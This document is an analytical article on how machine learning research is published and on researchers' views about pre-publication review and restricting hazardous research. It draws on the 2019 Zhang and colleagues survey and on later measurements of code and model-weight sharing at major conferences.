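# Machine learning researchers' views on pre-publication review and restricting hazardous research

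## How machine learning research is published and what restricting it can mean

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which computer systems learn to do a task from examples, without a programmer writing out the rules. Its researchers publish quickly and post their papers where anyone can read them, and many also release the programs and data behind the papers. In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2019) traces this openness to early leaders of the field, who wanted others to be able to check each advance and build on it. By 2019, a number of researchers were asking whether results that could do serious harm should be published the same way. Biologists and computer security specialists had faced that question earlier. Security researchers, for instance, often wait to disclose a software flaw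 publicly until the software's maker has had a chance to fix it.

Pre-publication review is a serious discussion, held before work that might do harm is published, of the ethical implications of publishing it. In a 2019 survey, 59% of machine learning researchers agreed that research institutions should practise it. A publication restriction is any decision to withhold, delay, redact or limit access to a paper, code, data or model. A review can end in full publication, so a researcher can favour review and oppose every restriction. Both fall under publication norms, a field's shared expectations about what researchers publish, when, where and in how much detail.

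### How a result reaches the public

Researchers usually release a finished result first as a preprint, a paper they post online without waiting for peer review. Most machine learning preprints go to arXiv, a free online archive that Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) call the field's predominant platform in *To ArXiv or not to ArXiv*. Volunteer moderators look at each submission before it appears. According to arXiv's page *Volunteer Moderators*, they check that a paper is in the right subject area and would interest professional researchers. If it looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and the paper goes up. ArXiv's description of the job does not include checking for possible harm. The archive now expects review articles and position papers in computer science to pass peer review elsewhere first, but The Decoder reports that ordinary research papers are unaffected.

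Peer review comes later, mostly at conferences. Computer science papers typically appear in final form at a conference, which has standing equal to a journal's or higher. Submissions to one of the largest, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). For the 2025 meeting, NeurIPS (2025) counted 21,921 technical reviewers and 641 ethics reviewers, who judge ethical problems in the papers sent to them.

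Those ethics reviewers see only a fraction of the papers. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) describes ethics review as a second round, mainly for papers that the technical reviewers have flagged, and asks each volunteer to take at most five. At five papers each, a pool the size of the 2025 one could read about 3,200 papers, or about 15% of that year's submissions. A harmful paper may therefore never reach an ethics reviewer if no technical reviewer recognises the harm.

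Timing matters even more, because a preprint can be public well before ethics review begins. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) sets the full-paper deadline at 6 May and the decision date at 24 September. The main period of ethics review ran from 6 to 20 July. A preprint posted on the day of the deadline would have been online for two months before ethics review began and for twenty weeks before the decision. NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026) permits preprints so that authors can get a public date stamp and reach other scientists promptly. Under the handbook, ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper. The program chairs can do so in extreme cases, but rejection does not remove the preprint.

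Early posting is common. Wang (2021), in *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?*, looked for arXiv versions of papers submitted to another large conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations, between 2017 and 2020. Wang found 1,158, and authors had posted 948 of them (82%) before the conference announced its decisions. Submissions that never reached arXiv aren't counted, so this is not the share of all submissions. Motives for posting early include speed and the fear that a rival will publish first. *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (2023) attributes the especially high rate of early posting among papers bound for slow-moving journals to this fear.

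Conferences can control the timing of preprints. Rastogi and colleagues report that, as of 2022, the Association for Computational Linguistics barred authors from posting a paper online from a month before the submission deadline until review ended, and some engineering venues forbade preprints before acceptance. These rules protected anonymous reviewing, so that a famous name would not sway reviewers. They were not designed to keep dangerous methods out of circulation, but they suggest that posting papers before review is a practice that machine learning's institutions have chosen to allow and could change.

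Researchers release code and models separately from the paper. They usually put code in an online repository such as GitHub, where anyone can copy it. NeurIPS encourages authors to submit code with their papers and requires reviewers to keep it confidential. Once it accepts a paper, it asks for a public link to the code. A trained model is made up of learned numbers called weights, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Developers can offer the weights as a download, or keep them on their own machines and let outsiders send requests to the model over the internet.

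### The parts that authors can withhold

A researcher who hesitates to publish a result can decide separately whether to release the idea, the method, the results, the code, the training data and the weights. In 2019, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm published pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps, for their poker program Pluribus, but withheld the program itself to avoid harming online poker players and companies. The group behind Face2Face, a system that changes a person's facial expressions in live video, published its papers without the code. John Leuner, who repeated a study that inferred sexual orientation from photographs of faces, did not disclose the source of his data.

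All three cases appear in Thilo Hagendorff's *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019), an early attempt to set out the whole range of choices. He uses "forbidden knowledge" to mean knowledge that people consider too sensitive, dangerous or taboo to produce or share. He ranks what researchers might release by how much it would enable a stranger to do, from least to most: the bare idea, a concept paper, pseudocode, a detailed paper, training data, trained models, source code and a ready-made product. A person needs less skill to misuse the releases later in this list.

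The upper half of the ranking is approximate. Someone who cannot pay to train a large model may have little use for its source code without the weights, but the weights can be enough to run it, even without the original training code. It would make sense to rank weights above code for a model that is expensive to train.

In a related scheme, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, distinguish three kinds of hazard by the people they might help. A product hazard is software that does harm as it stands, which helps people with hardly any technical ability. A data hazard is detailed information, such as code or a trained model, which helps people with some ability. An attention hazard is the suggestion that something would work, which helps people who had not thought of it. Precautions against these hazards can conflict. If researchers say nothing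 in public about voice cloning, they give swindlers fewer ideas, but telephone companies may do nothing about faked calls until the public is worried.

Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) point out in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* that few researchers or laboratories always publish a system that others can run, and that their reasons for not doing so are often practical or commercial. This makes it hard to tell whether a company that withholds something and cites safety is actually motivated by safety.

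### From reflection to no publication

In Hagendorff's scheme, researchers can post a finished paper at once as a preprint, send it through ordinary peer review, or submit it to a risk assessment before publication. The assessment can end in full publication, staged publication, distribution to selected recipients, or no publication. His diagram begins at the formal assessment and does not show who decides. The table below lists a wider range of steps, from the mildest to the most severe.

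| Step | Who decides | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|
| Author reflection | The authors | Nothing is withheld |
| Internal discussion | The research group or employer | Nothing is withheld |
| Outside review | Independent experts advise; authors, employer or conference decide | Yes, until the work is public |
| Delay | Authors or employer; a journal editor can demand it | Yes, though a rival may publish first |
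| Redaction | Authors, employer or editor | Yes, by publishing the missing part |
| Managed access | Whoever holds the model, data or method | Easy to widen; hard to narrow once users have copies |
| No publication | Authors or employer; an editor controls only one journal | Yes, by publishing later |

Reflection, discussion and outside review do not by themselves restrict publication. Google, for example, said in 2019 that it reviewed its research for potential abuse before making it available, which commits it to a discussion but not to a particular outcome. The mildest form of restriction is delay. In staged release, one form of delay, developers publish smaller or weaker versions of a model first and stronger ones later, and watch for misuse in between. OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 this way in 2019. Managed access means giving a model, dataset or method only to users who have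 been checked or approved.

Withholding research is easier to reverse than releasing it because, as Crootof puts it, researchers can always publish later but cannot rein in what they have published. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the access ratchet. For example, the developers of DeepNude, a program that turned photographs of women into fake nudes, stopped selling it shortly after launch, but Hagendorff found it still in use through various websites. Managed access through a developer's own machines avoids part of the problem, because the developer can close a user's account but would have no way to delete a downloaded copy.

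Withholding research in every doubtful case has drawbacks. Crootof warns that a strong rule of precaution would paralyse the field, since nobody can foresee every misuse and useful work would wait indefinitely. Hagendorff lists further drawbacks. Withholding makes results harder for other scientists to reproduce and check. Researchers also lose credit in a profession that rewards long lists of publications, which gives them a reason to play down the risks when asked to assess them. A well-publicised refusal to publish can also serve as marketing.

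Much depends on who decides whether to restrict research, and the organizations that know the most about the research tend to have the most at stake. Whittlestone and Ovadya argue that established procedures would make it harder for laboratories to cite the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves. Hagendorff goes further and proposes a state agency for AI. Until one exists, researchers, institutions, editors and independent committees would share the task.

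The most common objection to restricting publication is that somebody else will publish the same thing. Hagendorff answers that restraint by one group encourages restraint in others, and that another group may not make the discovery. His evidence that restraint spreads includes studies of how households adopt solar panels and how people change their diets, which is weak support for a claim about competing laboratories. Ovadya and Whittlestone give a better reply, which is that even a temporary delay can help if it gives others time to build defences. They concede, however, that two harmless papers may be dangerous in combination, and that a field may advance in steps so small that no single paper looks like the place to stop.

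### Dual use and three different worries

Work is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Voice cloning, for example, can help translate a film or imitate a relative in a phone scam. Much of machine learning is dual-use because researchers build general abilities and other people find uses for them. For this reason, Hagendorff thinks restricting foundational research is misguided and would limit only specific applied work. But the debate over publication covers at least three concerns, which call for different precautions.

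The most familiar worry is that others will misuse research, for example to commit fraud, spread disinformation or attack computer systems. Withholding code or weights raises the skill and money a criminal needs, even if the paper itself is public. The NeurIPS handbook takes this approach, saying that authors should release models with a high risk of misuse under safeguards that allow controlled use. It also asks for enough information to reproduce every result, so authors must decide for themselves how much to withhold.

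Harm to the people whom researchers study or classify is a separate problem, and it can occur when a system works as designed. The study that Leuner repeated, published by Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang in 2018, trained a neural network to detect sexual orientation from faces. Kosinski and Wang acknowledged a threat to the safety of gay men and women, but argued that not publishing would deprive them of the chance to protect themselves. Withholding the model's weights does little to contain the claim that such classification is possible, and it does nothing for people whose photographs were put into a dataset without their consent. Review before the research starts would help these people more than review before publication.

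Some researchers worry instead that open publication speeds up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a human being's, before anyone knows how to control it. In 2019, Hagendorff reported calls to halt all such research and found the discussion often far-fetched. For researchers with this worry, the hazardous part of a publication is the method, because other laboratories build on it. A detailed paper could do most of the damage even without code, and a restriction that satisfies someone worried about fraud might do almost nothing to address their concern. Agreement that a field should be careful about publishing can therefore hide disagreement about which of these harms to guard against.

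The main events between 2018 and 2026 fall in this order:

- 2018: Kosinski and Wang's study of faces; a proposal by Brent Hecht and colleagues that peer reviewers weigh the harms of computing research.
- 2019: the survey of machine learning researchers; OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2.
- 2020: the NeurIPS broader impact statement, a passage in each paper on its possible good and bad effects on society.
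- 2022: *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, a warning from researchers in AI for biology.
- 2026: AI companies' limits on papers and models.

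## The 2019 survey question on pre-publication review

The figure of 59% comes from a survey of people who had published at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) report the results in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. One question was about pre-publication review, and others covered topics such as trust in governments and companies and the use of AI in weapons.

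Respondents first read a definition of pre-publication review, under which researchers have a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publication whenever their work has some chance of adverse impacts. The discussion must include the lead and senior authors, last at least an hour, and be able to change what happens next, for example by leading to a decision not to publish parts of the research. Zhang and colleagues then asked respondents to consider the burden, including researchers' time, and to rate how much they agreed that institutions doing machine learning research, whether companies, governments or universities, should practise this kind of review.

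### The answers

| Answer | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 76 | 20.4% |
| Somewhat agree | 147 | 39.4% |
| Somewhat disagree | 72 | 19.3% |
| Strongly disagree | 54 | 14.5% |
| Don't know | 24 | 6.4% |
| Total | 373 | 100% |

The first two rows add up to 223 people out of 373, or 59.8%. Zhang and colleagues got 59% by rounding the two shares to 20% and 39% before adding them, so 60% is more accurate. Leaving out the people who answered "don't know" raises the figure to 64%, but 60% is better for most purposes because someone with no opinion about a policy does not support it.

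Of the 349 people who took a side, 219 (63%) did so mildly, choosing one of the two "somewhat" answers. Supporters outnumbered opponents by two to one in this group, but by only 76 to 54 among people with strong views. If these answers are typical, an institution that introduced review could expect most of its researchers to accept it without much enthusiasm and about one in seven to object strongly.

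In the abstract of their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues write that a "strong majority" favoured both pre-publication review and higher priority for AI safety research. Support for prioritising safety research, at 68%, was stronger than support for review. The same team's extended abstract, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), keeps "strong majority" for safety research but uses only "a majority" for review, which is more accurate. The field was divided over review in 2019, with more respondents in favour but a third opposed.

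### The people who took part

Zhang and colleagues emailed 3,030 researchers, and 524 of them (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Most of those invited had papers accepted at the 2018 meetings of NeurIPS or ICML. The others had papers at the 2015 meetings and had answered a 2016 survey about the future of AI. Half of the respondents finished within about 17 minutes. One in ten won a $250 gift card in a lottery.

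The survey ran from 16 September to 13 October 2019, when OpenAI was still withholding the full version of GPT-2, so many respondents may have had a recent case of restricted release in mind. It is hard to guess whether this made them more or less supportive of pre-publication review, since a researcher could have seen GPT-2 as an example of caution or as a warning about where discussions of restricting research lead.

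*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), a second paper on the same survey, reports that a technical error left some questions out of part of the sample's questionnaires, and that people completed a corrected version between 10 and 14 March 2020. If the question on review was among the missing ones, some of the answers date from five months later, after the full GPT-2 had come out. The two papers also count participants differently. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, 524 of 2,652 authors at the 2018 meetings responded (20%), as did another 84 of 352 people who had taken the 2016 survey. The main paper gives 524 as the total for everyone. The counts cannot both be right, but the difference is too small to affect what follows.

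The gap between the 524 participants and the 373 people in the table is larger. The other 151 have no recorded answer on review, not even "don't know". Some people stopped partway through the survey, and the faulty questionnaires may account for other missing answers. The 60% figure is therefore based on answers from 12% of the people Zhang and colleagues invited.

The invited group also differs from machine learning as a whole, because everyone in it had a paper accepted at a highly competitive conference. Zhang and colleagues note that this may underweight people in industry who work on products and publish less, and that the sample may lean towards theoretical research. Product teams could matter a great deal to a publication policy, because they may hold models and data that no academic group could produce. Of the respondents, 54% worked in North America, 33% in Europe and 12% in Asia,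 so we can infer little from the result about support for review in Chinese laboratories. Men made up 91% of respondents and 89% of non-respondents, which suggests that the imbalance comes from the field and not from who chose to reply.

### Chance and non-response

Even a perfectly random sample can differ by chance from the group it represents. For a share p among n people, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which is 2.5 percentage points when p = 0.598 and n = 373. The usual 95% margin is about twice that. Accounting only for chance, the range for support is therefore 55% to 65%, or 59% to 69% without the "don't know" answers, and both ranges are entirely above 50%.

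That calculation assumes that the respondents were a random selection of those invited, but they chose to take part. Suppose that 60% of the 17% who replied agree with pre-publication review, along with an unknown share x of the 83% who did not reply. Support in the whole group is then 0.17 × 0.60 + 0.83x, which falls below one half if fewer than about 48% of the non-respondents agree. Counting everyone who gave no answer on review as a non-respondent raises this threshold to 49%. With the higher response rate in the forecasting paper, it stays at 48%.

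So the non-respondents would need to be some 12 points less favourable than the respondents to cancel the majority. A gap half that size would still bring overall support down to about 55%. Nobody can measure this gap directly, but Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of it. They collected public information about the respondents and about a random sample of 446 people who had not replied, and compared the two groups:

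| Characteristic | Respondents | Non-respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Work in academia | 80% | 68% |
| Work in industry | 35% | 36% |
| Enrolled in a PhD | 33% | 20% |
| Average h-index | 14.4 | 19.7 |

A researcher with an h-index of 14 has published 14 papers with at least 14 citations each. The shares add up to more than 100% because some people work in both academia and industry. When Zhang and colleagues considered all the characteristics together, two differences remained statistically significant: respondents were more likely to work in academia and had lower h-indexes. The difference in PhD enrolment was no longer significant, presumably because students mostly work in universities and have had little time to gather citations.

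Zhang and colleagues concluded that they saw no evidence of worrying response bias, which is reasonable for the characteristics they measured. They do not break down the answers on pre-publication review by workplace, but if academics were 30 points more likely than everyone else to favour review, the 12-point gap in academic employment would make non-respondents only about 4 points less favourable. That is a third of the difference needed to remove the majority.

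The comparison is less reassuring about opinions, because job and citation count are weak evidence of whether someone cares about research ethics. A person who finds such questions tiresome has an obvious reason not to complete a survey with many of them. The survey limited this effect by also asking about the future of AI and where researchers wanted to live, which could attract people with no interest in ethics, and by offering gift cards, which gave everyone another reason to reply. Even so, there could be *concerning* response bias that a table of jobs and degrees would not show. The 2022 extended abstract lists the differences in h-index and workplace among the survey's limitations and does not include the earlier reassurance.

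The difference in seniority also matters because a survey counts every response equally, while members of a laboratory have unequal influence over its decisions. Senior researchers, who are underrepresented among the respondents, usually decide whether a group will spend an hour discussing a paper and what happens afterwards. A majority that depended on doctoral students would affect a laboratory's practice less than the same majority among the people who run it.

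### How the wording may have shaped agreement

Respondents could agree or disagree, strongly or somewhat, or answer "don't know", but they could not choose a neutral answer. Many respondents chose the middle answer on other survey questions where Zhang and colleagues offered one. About 24% wanted AI safety research to have the same priority as before, and 23% neither supported nor opposed Google's decision not to renew a contract for Project Maven, a military image-analysis project.

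If the question had offered a middle answer and 37 of the 147 people who somewhat agreed had chosen it, support would have fallen to 186 out of 373, just under half. If 24% of the people who gave each answer had chosen the middle one instead, about 45% of all respondents would have agreed and 26% disagreed. Supporters would still have outnumbered opponents by the same ratio, nearly nine to five, so that ratio is a more robust finding than the majority. Leaving out the midpoint is defensible because it makes people reveal which way they lean, though leaning towards a view is weaker than holding a settled one.

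"Some chance of adverse impacts" is also a low threshold for review. Most machine learning research has some chance of doing harm, if only because so much of it is dual-use, so the policy, read literally, would require an hour's meeting for almost every paper. If it had applied to all 21,575 submissions to NeurIPS in 2025, two people per paper would have spent about 43,000 hours in discussion. That is little compared with the time it takes to write that many papers, but it is a lot of time to spend on work that is mostly harmless. Two respondents with the same views on dangerous papers could therefore have given different answers. One might have taken the phrase literally and rejected the proposal as wasteful, while the other might have pictured only an unusually dangerous paper and accepted it.

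The definition also leaves out who makes the final decision. It requires the authors to be present, but no outside expert, ethics board or manager, and it gives nobody a veto. A meeting would count as review whether two authors talked for an hour and decided to publish everything or a company's managers used it to block a paper. Zhang and colleagues describe the ethics review at NeurIPS in 2020, in which outside advisers examined submissions, as a form of pre-publication review. It may be one in a broad sense, but respondents who agreed to a discussion among authors were not endorsing that kind of review.

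The definition included withholding parts of the research as a possible result, so supporters accepted, at least in principle, that a discussion could end that way. They did not say how often it should, or for what kind of work. The 60% is therefore good evidence of support for talking seriously about harm before publication, but weak evidence of support for restricting publication.

Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. Some of the 126 opponents may want no limits on publication at all. Others may think the meetings would take too much time, or may favour review in companies but not in universities, a distinction they could not express in answering a single question. Some could even have disagreed because they thought a review run by the authors would be too weak to be worthwhile. Separate questions about the discussion, the outside check and the power to withhold would have revealed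 these positions.

Respondents were also judging a general policy of discussion before publication, which is easier to support than delaying one's own finished result when a rival group is close to publishing. On military uses of AI, Zhang and colleagues asked opponents of each use what they would do if their own organization took it up. Of those who opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid the project and 42% said they would resign or threaten to. These answers are also hypothetical, but they indicate what respondents might give up for their views. The question on review had no such follow-up, so respondents did not say whether they had ever held such a discussion or would delay a paper because of one.

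The order of the questions may have increased support for review. Zhang and colleagues print the questions largely in the order respondents saw them, and the one on review comes after items on autonomous weapons, surveillance and Google's military contract. Respondents who had just been thinking about the worst uses of AI may have been more inclined to favour caution. People also tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, and here agreeing meant supporting review.

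Respondents to the same survey were sensitive to wording. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked in two ways when AI would match human abilities. Some people gave a probability for each year on a list, and others gave a year for each probability on a list. The second group expected human-level AI significantly sooner. The question on review had only one version, so there is no way to estimate how much a different wording would have changed the 60% figure. A clearer description of the dangerous work in question might have raised it by winning over some of the people who worried about wasted time.

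### Views on AI safety

Respondents' answers to two other questions help predict whether they supported review. Zhang and colleagues asked how familiar they were with AI safety research, on a scale from 0 to 4, and whether it should have more or less priority, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to 2 ("much more"). They defined AI safety research broadly, as work that makes AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. This covers ordinary engineering problems, such as a system that fails on unfamiliar data, as well as fears about very powerful AI.

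Zhang and colleagues then used regressions to estimate how average support for review changed with people's familiarity with safety research and the priority they thought it should have. Support was scored from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), with no zero. Among the 257 people analyzed, each added point of familiarity was associated with 0.15 points more support, and each added point of priority with 0.26 points more. Both associations were statistically significant, and they hardly changed when the researchers put the two answers into one model (0.15 and 0.25). Knowing about safety research and wanting more of it therefore each seem to be associated with support for review, independently of the other.

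Neither association is large. Somebody very familiar with safety research would score about 0.6 points higher than somebody who had never heard of it, which is less than the distance between "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree". With so few people, the estimates are also imprecise, with 95% ranges of about 0.06 to 0.24 for familiarity and 0.09 to 0.42 for priority. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the two answers together explain only about 5% of the variation in support, so many people must have favoured review despite having little interest in AI safety, or opposed it despite wanting more safety research.

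The regressions don't show that learning about AI safety makes people favour review, since a cautious person may be drawn to both. Zhang and colleagues take the results as a sign that researchers want to address the misuse of their work, but the question was more broadly about adverse impacts and the ethics of publishing. A respondent could have been thinking of people whose photographs end up in a dataset rather than criminals misusing the research. The same two attitudes did not significantly predict how openly respondents thought research should be shared, which is another reason not to treat support for review as support for secrecy.

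These figures can also be used to test the worry about non-response. Moving 12% of people from "somewhat agree" to "somewhat disagree" would lower the average score by 0.24 points. For a difference in familiarity alone to produce that drop, non-respondents would have to average 1.6 points lower on familiarity than respondents, who averaged 2.2. Most non-respondents would then have barely heard of AI safety, which is hard to believe of people who publish at these conferences. For a difference in priority alone to produce it, non-respondents would on average have to want no change in the priority of safety research, which is also a big gap but a less implausible one.

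It is easier to imagine that the non-respondents were lower on both scales, and a difference of 0.6 points on each would be just enough to remove the majority. This test is crude because it assumes that associations among the respondents also hold for the non-respondents, and it ignores other reasons for not replying. It suggests that a majority of the invited authors probably favoured review, as defined, but that true support may well have been closer to 55% than to 60%.

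### Support since 2019

The result is now seven years old, and opinions in this field can change quickly. The share of researchers who wanted AI safety research to have more priority rose from 49% in the 2016 survey to 68% in 2019, though part of that rise may have come from Zhang and colleagues' new definition of safety research. To measure a change in support for review, a new survey would have to keep the 2019 definition of review, despite its faults, or ask the old and new versions side by side. Zhang and colleagues recommended surveying the same people over time and including more researchers from industry.

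Other researchers can do little further analysis of the 2019 answers because Zhang and colleagues withheld the individual records. They had promised respondents privacy, and the group is small enough that outsiders might identify people in it. They published detailed breakdowns instead, but nobody outside the team can check, for example, whether the 76 strong supporters of review were also the people most willing to keep a trained model private.

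Later surveys don't necessarily fill the gap. *Thorny Roses* (2023), a study of dual use in natural language processing (AI that deals with human language), includes questions on how well researchers' institutions support them in preventing misuse and on what measures they take themselves. The second question comes closer to measuring what researchers do than anything Zhang and colleagues asked about publication. But a researcher may feel unsupported and still oppose mandatory review, so the answers cannot show whether the 60% has grown or shrunk.

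## What researchers say must be shared, and what they share

In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues also asked how openly researchers should share their work. Each respondent rated three parts of a research project, picked at random from a list of seven, on a scale from 0 to 5. A 5 meant that researchers must share that part every time, a 4 that they need a very strong reason not to, a 3 that they are encouraged to, a 2 that sharing is preferable but not paramount, a 1 that the choice is entirely theirs, and a 0 that it doesn't matter.

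| Part of the research | Average rating | Academia | Industry | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level description of methods | 4.81 | 4.81 | 4.80 | 172 |
| Results | 4.63 | 4.63 | 4.65 | 174 |
| Detailed description of methods | 4.52 | 4.47 | 4.53 | 161 |
| Algorithms | 4.30 | 4.35 | 4.06 | 153 |
| Code | 3.74 | 3.77 | 3.61 | 143 |
| Training data | 3.54 | 3.60 | 3.28 | 173 |
| Trained model | 3.46 | 3.54 | 3.05 | 143 |

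Of those who rated the high-level description of methods, 84% said that researchers must always share it, but only 22% of those who rated the trained model said the same. There were 1,119 ratings in total, equal to three for each of 373 people, and 373 people answered the question on pre-publication review.

Every average is above 3, so respondents leaned towards sharing everything. But the scale had no option for saying that researchers should keep something private. A respondent who wanted the weights of a dangerous model kept secret could only choose a low number, which meant that the choice was up to the researchers or didn't matter. The answers therefore measure how strong an obligation to share people felt, but not their support for restricting publication.

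Respondents' views on what must be shared help to interpret their support for review. If 60% favoured a review that could hold back parts of a paper, and 84% would always require the general method to be shared, at least two in five must have held both views. These views are compatible if the part held back is the code or the model. Nearly four in five respondents allowed at least some exceptions for trained models, so a policy of describing the method but keeping the weights private would have conflicted with few respondents' stated principles.

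### Why models, data and code came last

The ranking looks much like the reverse of Hagendorff's list of what enables a stranger to do harm. Respondents felt the strongest duty to share ideas and results, and the weakest to share things that someone with little skill could use. They may have had misuse in mind, but the ranking alone does not show this.

The question didn't mention harm, though, and there are more ordinary explanations. A paper has to include a method and results, but papers are often published without code. Preparing code for strangers takes work, training data may include private records, and a company may want to sell its trained model. The gap between academia and industry is about half a point for trained models and almost nothing for the general method, which is the pattern commercial motives would produce. But Zhang and colleagues found no significant differences between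 the two groups, and only 42 people in industry rated the trained model, so the pattern may be due to chance.

Answers differed more by the region where people took their first degrees. Those who studied in Asia gave trained models an average of 4.04, compared with 3.29 for Europe and 3.16 for North America. The gap between Asia and North America is nearly four times its standard error, which would be unlikely to arise by chance even among many possible comparisons. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the gap, which may reflect different customs about releasing models. It suggests that the overall average hides real disagreement.

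If fear of misuse lay behind the low ratings, people who knew about AI safety or wanted more work on it should have been less keen on sharing. Zhang and colleagues tested something close to this. They averaged each respondent's three ratings and ran a regression on the same two attitudes that predicted support for review:

| Attitude | Change in support for review per point (scale −2 to 2) | Change in openness per point (scale 0 to 5) |
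|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI safety research | +0.15 | −0.044 |
| Priority for AI safety research | +0.26 | +0.021 |

Neither association with openness was statistically significant among the 256 people in the analysis, and including both attitudes in one model hardly changed the associations. At face value, the estimate implies that someone very familiar with safety research would score only about 0.18 points lower on openness than someone who had never heard of it. Respondents who cared about safety wanted more discussion before publication, but they did not score noticeably lower on openness.

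The test is crude because it averages each person's ratings of a random selection of parts. One respondent might have rated methods, results and algorithms, and another code, data and the trained model, so people's averages varied partly because of the random draw. Averaging would also hide an effect confined to trained models. A safety-minded researcher who wanted every method published and every powerful model withheld might score about the same as other researchers. A separate regression for each part would have been more useful.

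### How much researchers share

Researchers' sharing is easier to observe than their beliefs, but the measured rate depends heavily on what counts as sharing. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a large language model to read 56,800 papers from NeurIPS, ICML, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and two broader AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI. Among papers that reported experiments, 13% had open code in 2014 and 69% did in 2024. Over the same period, the proportion with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%, and the proportion with neither fell from 29% to 4%.

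These measures are generous. A paper counted as having open code if it gave a link, whether or not the link worked, and as having open data if it used a well-known public dataset. The open-data figure is therefore weak evidence of how often researchers release data they collected themselves.

Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, followed the links. They tried to download each repository and had a language model check whether it contained code and weights. A stricter count comes from *Paper2Code* (2025), which looked only for a GitHub address in the abstract. For 2024, the three methods give very different answers:

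| What counts as sharing code | Conferences | Share of papers in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The paper states a link to code | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI (experimental papers) | 69% |
| A repository that contains code | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR | 49% |
| A GitHub address in the abstract | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR | 19.5% |

The middle figure is the best guide to what an outsider could obtain. Plenty of authors put their link in the body of the paper, so the lowest count misses them, while the highest includes dead links and empty repositories. Hicsonmez and colleagues found it easy to locate repositories that had promised code for more than a year. The counts they published for each conference also give the newest figures, here as shares of all accepted papers:

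| Conference | Code, 2021 | Code, 2024 | Code, 2025 | Weights, 2021 | Weights, 2024 | Weights, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 38% | 51% | 49% | 14% | 21% | 17% |
| ICLR | 48% | 52% | 51% | 19% | 22% | 22% |
| ICML | 31% | 44% | 44% | 11% | 16% | 16% |

Code sharing mostly levelled off in 2025 at the three conferences in the table, although Hicsonmez and colleagues describe a marked decline at every conference they studied. It did fall at the International Conference on Computer Vision, from 48% in 2023 to 41% in 2025. Among the three conferences in the table, the exception was code for training a model, as opposed to running one, which fell at NeurIPS from 47% of papers to 36% in a single year. Some of that fall may reflect timing, since authors often post code months after a paper and those of the 2025 papers had had less time to do so.

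Researchers share weights much less often than code, which matches the order of the survey ratings. In 2025, about 18% of papers at the three conferences came with weights. This figure understates researchers' willingness to share them, because a theoretical paper may have no model to release. But even among papers with code, only 37% also came with weights.

Researchers share code less often than the survey's respondents think they should. The average answer for code was 3.74, close to the answer that researchers need a very strong reason not to share it, but half of the papers in 2025 came without code. Few of those authors can have had a very strong reason. In the experience of Hicsonmez and colleagues, researchers usually don't share code because nobody had time to tidy it, the programmer left, or a company objected on legal, security or competitive grounds. Of these reasons, only security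 could include concern about misuse, and they do not elaborate on it.

Papers so often lack a code repository that its absence is not evidence of caution about hazardous research. A researcher who did want to withhold code for safety could usually do so without breaking any rule or explaining why. Coakley and colleagues would like to make sharing the default and ask authors who withhold code or data to state their reasons. They propose this to make results easier to check, but it would also reveal how often researchers withhold work because they worry about misuse.

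People who care about reproducibility and people who worry about misuse can want opposite things from the same release. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe a compromise that the field usually accepts from companies, in which they release the weights and the code for running a model but not the code for training it. Others can then check some of the results while the company keeps its training method private. But for someone worried about misuse, the working model is the most dangerous part to release.

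Researchers also have a professional incentive to share code. Papers with public code have more than twice as many citations on average as papers without it, according to Hicsonmez and colleagues. They point out that this is only a correlation, and better-funded groups may produce both more code and more influential papers. But an author deciding whether to withhold code is likely to notice the difference in citations.

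Papers with an industry author are about as open as purely academic papers. Coakley and colleagues compared the two groups on seven practices, including sharing code and describing hardware, for each conference and year. Papers with an industry author did better in 200 comparisons and purely academic papers in 177, with one tie, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of papers with an industry author has fallen since its peak between 2018 and 2021, and Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may now publish mainly work that no longer gives them a competitive advantage. The rates in this section cover only published papers, so research that companies keep private doesn't lower them.

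### What checklists changed

Conferences have tried to improve sharing with reproducibility checklists, on which authors say whether they have provided code, data and other details. NeurIPS introduced one in 2019, AAAI and IJCAI in 2021, and ICML in 2023. ICLR has invited an optional statement since 2022.

Coakley and colleagues measured how fast each of the seven practices was spreading at each conference before and after it introduced a checklist. If the checklists had made no difference, roughly half of the 35 trends should have become steeper by chance. Fifteen did, so there is no sign that checklists made the practices spread faster. At NeurIPS, open code was spreading by 5.0 percentage points a year before the checklist and 4.9 afterwards.

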